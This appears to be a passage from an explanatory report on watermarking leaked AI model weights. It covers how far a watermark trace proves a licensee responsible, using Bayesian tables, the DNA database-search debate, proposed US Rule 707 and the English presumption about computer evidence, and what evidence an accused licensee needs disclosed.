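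A receipt that records the file's hash cannot replace the mark in the weights, because changing a single weight changes the hash. The receipt also doesn't stop a developer in a symmetric scheme from leaking its own duplicate of the recipient's marked copy.

Protected hardware could handle both training and testing. A program in a sealed area of a processor would load the base weights, draw the licensee's codeword and train the mark into a copy. It would then run the agreed tests, encrypt the copy with the licensee's key and erase everything else. The program works on unencrypted numbers inside the sealed area, so it avoids the extra computation that homomorphic encryption requires. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program, which the licensee can compare with code that its own experts have examined.

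Both parties then have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and they may disagree about where to put the machine. If it is in the developer's building, the developer could try to break into the sealed area and copy the finished model. If it is in the licensee's building, the licensee could try to extract the unmarked weights, which are worth more. An independent data centre would give neither party easy access, but either could bribe its staff.

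The program would also have to give the developer enough information to trace a leak. It could release half the codeword, as in the asymmetric Tardos scheme, and leave the other half with the licensee for a judge to examine.

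## How much a trace proves against the accused

Suppose a leaked file matches licensee 212's mark, and the developer's expert testifies that an innocent licensee would match by chance only once in 600,000 leaks. That figure is the probability of a match if the licensee is innocent. The judge needs the probability that the licensee is innocent given the match, which also depends on how likely it was, before anyone read the mark, that licensee 212 leaked the file. Statisticians call confusing these two probabilities the prosecutor's fallacy. A judge who made this mistake would conclude that licensee 212 has only a 1 in 600,000 chance of being innocent.

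### The chance of guilt after a match

Suppose that licensee 212 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of deliberately leaking its copy during its licence, and a 1 in 2,000 chance of having it stolen, including by an employee acting against orders. Suppose also that the same copy had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking from the developer's side, and that there was a 1 in a million chance of some other leak falsely matching licensee 212. The last figure assumes that the other 999 licensees face the same risks and so should produce about 0.6 leaks between them, each with a 1 in 600,000 chance of matching by accident.

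Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives the chance of each explanation once the trace has found a match. If the mark is legible, the first three events always produce one, so the judge can divide each prior chance by the total of all four:

P(deliberate leak | match) = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.0005 + 0.00001 + 0.000001) ≈ 16%

| Explanation | Chance before the trace | Chance given the match |
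|---|---|---|
| Licensee 212 deliberately leaked its copy | 1 in 10,000 | 16.4% |
| Someone stole the copy from licensee 212 | 1 in 2,000 | 81.8% |
| The copy leaked from the developer's side | 1 in 100,000 | 1.6% |
| Another leak falsely matched | 1 in a million | 0.2% |

The match is strong evidence, since it makes both a deliberate leak and a theft about 1,600 times as likely as before. Because both rise by the same factor, theft remains five times as likely as a deliberate leak.

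The expert's figure of 1 in 600,000 covers only accidental matches. An innocent licensee, meaning one who did not deliberately release the file, has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being matched at some point during the licence, nearly all of it due to theft.

### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

Nobody has good figures for how often licensees leak models or have models stolen from them. A judge should therefore ask how much the answer depends on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of the four prior chances and holds the other three fixed.

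| Changed assumption | Deliberate leak | Theft | Developer's side | False match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 81.8% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Strong security cuts the chance of theft to 1 in 20,000 | 62.1% | 31.1% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| A motive raises the chance of a deliberate leak to 1 in 1,000 | 66.2% | 33.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Poor security raises the developer's chance of a leak to 1 in 2,000 | 9.1% | 45.4% | 45.4% | 0.1% |
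| A loose threshold raises the chance of a false match to 1 in 2,000 | 9.0% | 45.0% | 0.9% | 45.0% |
| Longer codewords cut the chance of a false match to 1 in a billion | 16.4% | 82.0% | 1.6% | Almost zero |

In four of the six rows, the probability that the file came from the licensee's systems is at least 93%. That conclusion fails only if the developer's security is poor or its threshold is too loose, and an outside expert can investigate both. The probability that the licensee leaked the file on purpose is much lower, ranging from 9% to 66%.

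The last row matters most for a developer that wants to improve its evidence. Making false matches a thousand times rarer leaves the chance of a deliberate leak at about 16%, because false matches were already the least likely explanation.

Evidence from outside the file can change the probability of a deliberate leak far more. Suppose investigators find signs of a break-in that would be 50 times as likely after a theft as under any other explanation. The chance of a deliberate leak then falls from 16% to about 0.4%. If they instead find a manager's message offering the weights for sale, and that message is 100 times as likely after a deliberate leak as otherwise, the chance rises from 16% to about 95%.

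### The dispute over database searches

Police face a similar problem when they find a suspect by searching a database for a match to crime-scene DNA. In 1996 the US National Research Council recommended, in *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence*, that experts multiply the probability of a chance match by the number of people in the database. The union bound gives the same correction for many comparisons. That year the statisticians David Balding and Peter Donnelly argued that a search slightly strengthens the case against the person it finds, because it also rules out everyone else in the database.

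The two sides answered different questions. The Council's figure is roughly the chance that a search would produce a match if the real source were not in the database. Balding and Donnelly compared the probability of the search results if the suspect were the source with their probability if someone else were.

Suppose the police have DNA from all one million residents of an island, one of whom must have committed the crime, and that an innocent person has a one in a million chance of matching. If exactly one resident matches and the laboratory made no mistakes, that resident must be the source, since the search has ruled out everybody else. Yet the Council's method gives an adjusted figure of 1, which makes the match look worthless.

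A codebook is closer to the island than to an ordinary police database, because it should list every copy the developer has issued. What remains outside it is mainly unrelated models and any copies that the developer failed to record. Let u be the chance, before the search, that the suspect file is not an issued copy at all. Suppose that the N licensees are equally likely sources, that the true source always passes the threshold, and that licensee 212 alone matches. The odds that the match is right are then

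(1 − u)/N to up

where p is the false-match probability per recipient. With 1,000 licensees and p at one in a million, the Council's figure is 1 in 1,000 whatever the value of u, but the chance that the match is false varies enormously:

| File traced | u | Chance that the match is false |
|---|---|---|
| One that has passed a good ownership check | 10% | 1 in 9,000 |
| One that merely looks suspicious | 90% | About 1 in 110 |
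| One picked up in a scan of public models | 99.9% | 1 in 2 |

A developer should use the Council's method to choose its threshold before any leak, since this limits how often it will wrongly identify an innocent licensee as the source. A judge with one accused licensee and one file should use Balding and Donnelly's method. It also accounts for the codebook's size, because each of 1,000 equally plausible licensees starts with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the source. Multiplying by 1,000 again would count the codebook's size twice. However, if damage to the mark could have pushed the true source below the threshold, the search has not ruled out the other licensees.

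Balding and Donnelly's approach also requires the actual score, not just whether it passed the threshold. In the earlier 128-bit example, one bit in four was misread and the developer lowered its threshold to 88. An innocent licensee then has about a 1 in 75,000 chance of scoring 88 or more. But a score of exactly 88 is only about 2,850 times as likely for the true source as for an innocent licensee, while a score of 96 is about 19 million times as likely. An expert who quoted only the 1 in 75,000 would make a score of 88 seem like much stronger evidence than it is.

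### What a developer can do with the result

The same match may justify one response and not another:

| Response | What the developer should be able to show | Is the trace enough in the first example? |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | A reasonable lead | Yes |
| Withhold new models | The licensee's copy probably escaped from its systems | Usually, at 98% |
| Claim damages for failing to keep the copy safe | The same, as more likely than not, plus a duty in the contract | Perhaps, if the contract makes the licensee answer for any escape |
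| Claim damages for a deliberate leak | The licensee more likely than not released the file | No, at 16% |
| Prosecute | A particular defendant's guilt beyond reasonable doubt | No |

An inquiry needs the least evidence because it can clear the licensee as well as incriminate it. Even an uncertified lead from ZK-Trace could justify asking a licensee to preserve its logs. The developer should examine its own logs at the same time, and tell nobody outside the inquiry which licensee the trace points to.

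Suspending a licensee's access can protect the next model, although it cannot recover a file that has already leaked. Whether the licensee leaked the file or had it stolen hardly matters for this purpose, because an intruder may still be in its network. Withholding new deliveries for a few weeks is therefore easier to justify than ordering a bank or hospital to switch off a model it relies on. In the example, an immediate shutdown would punish the victim of a theft about five times as often as it would punish a leaker.

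In a civil claim, the developer generally has to show that its case is more likely than not. If it can rely on a custody clause, it doesn't have to prove who released the file. The mark alone is not enough to show that the licensee leaked the file on purpose, unless deliberate leaking was already more likely than all the other explanations combined. A criminal charge is harder to prove because it usually requires proof of what a particular person did and intended, and the mark identifies only a company's copy.

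### American rules for machine-generated evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires a party that calls an expert to show that the expert's methods are more likely than not reliable. The rule does not clearly apply if the party offers a computer's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a facial recognition result presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button". A developer's employee who ran a tracing program without understanding it would be the same kind of witness.

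The Committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to such output. It voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. The legal scholar Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

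Rule 707 is still a proposal. The Committee revised it in May 2026 but decided not to advance it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The Committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

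Even if a court adopted the revised draft, it might not cover a trace. The first draft applied to "machine-generated" evidence, which many commentators considered too broad, and Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead. A trace would fit either description, but the revised draft covers only artificial intelligence, defined as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A developer could argue that its tracing program only counts matching symbols, and that the only AI in the case is the leaked model.

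The draft is still a useful guide to what a judge should ask. The draft rule would ordinarily require an expert and always require notice to the other side. In the accompanying note, the Committee asks whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether its output can be reproduced, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. A developer that had tested only undamaged copies would struggle to show such validation if the leaked file had lost half its mark. The Committee also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

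### The British review after the Post Office scandal

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. An earlier rule, section 69, required proof that the computer was working properly. Parliament's repeal took effect in 2000, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*.

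The Post Office then relied on faulty accounting software called Horizon to prosecute people who ran its local branches, and courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them. Probable Futures, an academic project that responded to the Ministry's review, points out that the accused had been unable to rebut the presumption. It wants prosecutors and software developers to have to prove that a system is reliable. It also wants prosecutors to acknowledge that known error rates can help the defence.

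An accused licensee would be in a similar position, because its accuser also owns the system, keeps the records and knows the most about the faults. The presumption would cover only whether the tracing program was working. It would not establish that the codebook was accurate, that nobody had copied the licensee's codeword or that the licensee released the file.

The Ministry opened its review in January 2025. According to EWI's *Podcast Episode 32* (2025), the Ministry wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, including the output of AI and algorithms, but not evidence that a device merely records. A trace would probably count as generated evidence, but an access log might count as recorded evidence, so the developer could still rely on the presumption for the logs it used to show that its own systems were secure.

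The presumption was still in place in March 2026, when the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have set conditions for admitting computer evidence in criminal cases. JUSTICE, a law reform charity, had supported the amendment in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that peers instead expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. But in June 2026 the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2026) agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible, which remained a matter for the common law.

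Reforming only criminal cases would also do little for most accused licensees, since a developer is more likely to sue than to persuade prosecutors to act. One peer asked the government to deal with civil procedure as well. Another, Baroness Kidron, asked how someone could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system that produced it.

### What the accused needs to see

A licensee that wants to contest a trace needs several kinds of evidence, most of which the developer holds:

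| Evidence | Error it could expose | Danger in disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| The leaked file, and a record of who found it and where | A planted file or a false account of its source | Slight if the file is already public |
| The licensee's codeword, the symbols read from the file and the dated commitment | A misreading or an altered codebook | Someone could use the codeword to frame the licensee |
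| The other licensees' scores, without names | A match no closer than an innocent licensee might get | Slight |
| The number of files scanned and tests run | Comparisons that the developer did not count | Slight |
| Test results for damaged copies and unrelated models | An error rate that does not apply to this file | Slight |
| Delivery records and the developer's access logs | A copy sent to the wrong company, or a leak from the developer | They may reveal weaknesses in the developer's security |
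| The triggers and the method of reading the mark | A trigger that many models answer in the same way | Other licensees could remove their marks |

The developer can hand over much of this without revealing how its marks work, so a general appeal to secrecy should not excuse withholding it. The item in the last row is harder to disclose safely. In PPMoE, the same triggers reveal the codeword in every copy, so disclosing them to one licensee would endanger the marks of all 1,000. If key-response pairs differ for each recipient, the developer can disclose the accused licensee's pairs alone. In ZK-Trace, the method of reading the marks is already public, and only the codewords need protection.

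A court could let an independent expert examine the secrets under a confidentiality order. The expert should be able to rerun the trace, try decoy codewords and test the triggers on other companies' models. The licensee should have a say in choosing the expert, and its own specialists should be able to propose tests. Otherwise the licensee would have to trust a single outsider's assessment of a system that its accuser built.

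The expert could also blind-test the developer on an unlabelled mixture of marked copies, damaged copies and unrelated models. This checks the procedure without revealing it to the licensee. However, the developer would have to run the trace on about 300 unrelated models without naming anyone to bring the limit on its false-accusation probability down to 1% per model.

Alternatively, the developer could give a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the score correctly from the codebook it had committed to. The licensee would know that the arithmetic was right without seeing anyone else's codeword. The proof would not show whether the codebook had been stolen or the file had come from the developer's own servers.

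If the developer will not let even an independent expert test the method, the court should give the trace little or no weight. The developer chose a mark that depends on secrecy and can decide whether using it against one licensee is worth the risk to the others. The licensee has no such choice and cannot show that the trace was wrong without access to the method.
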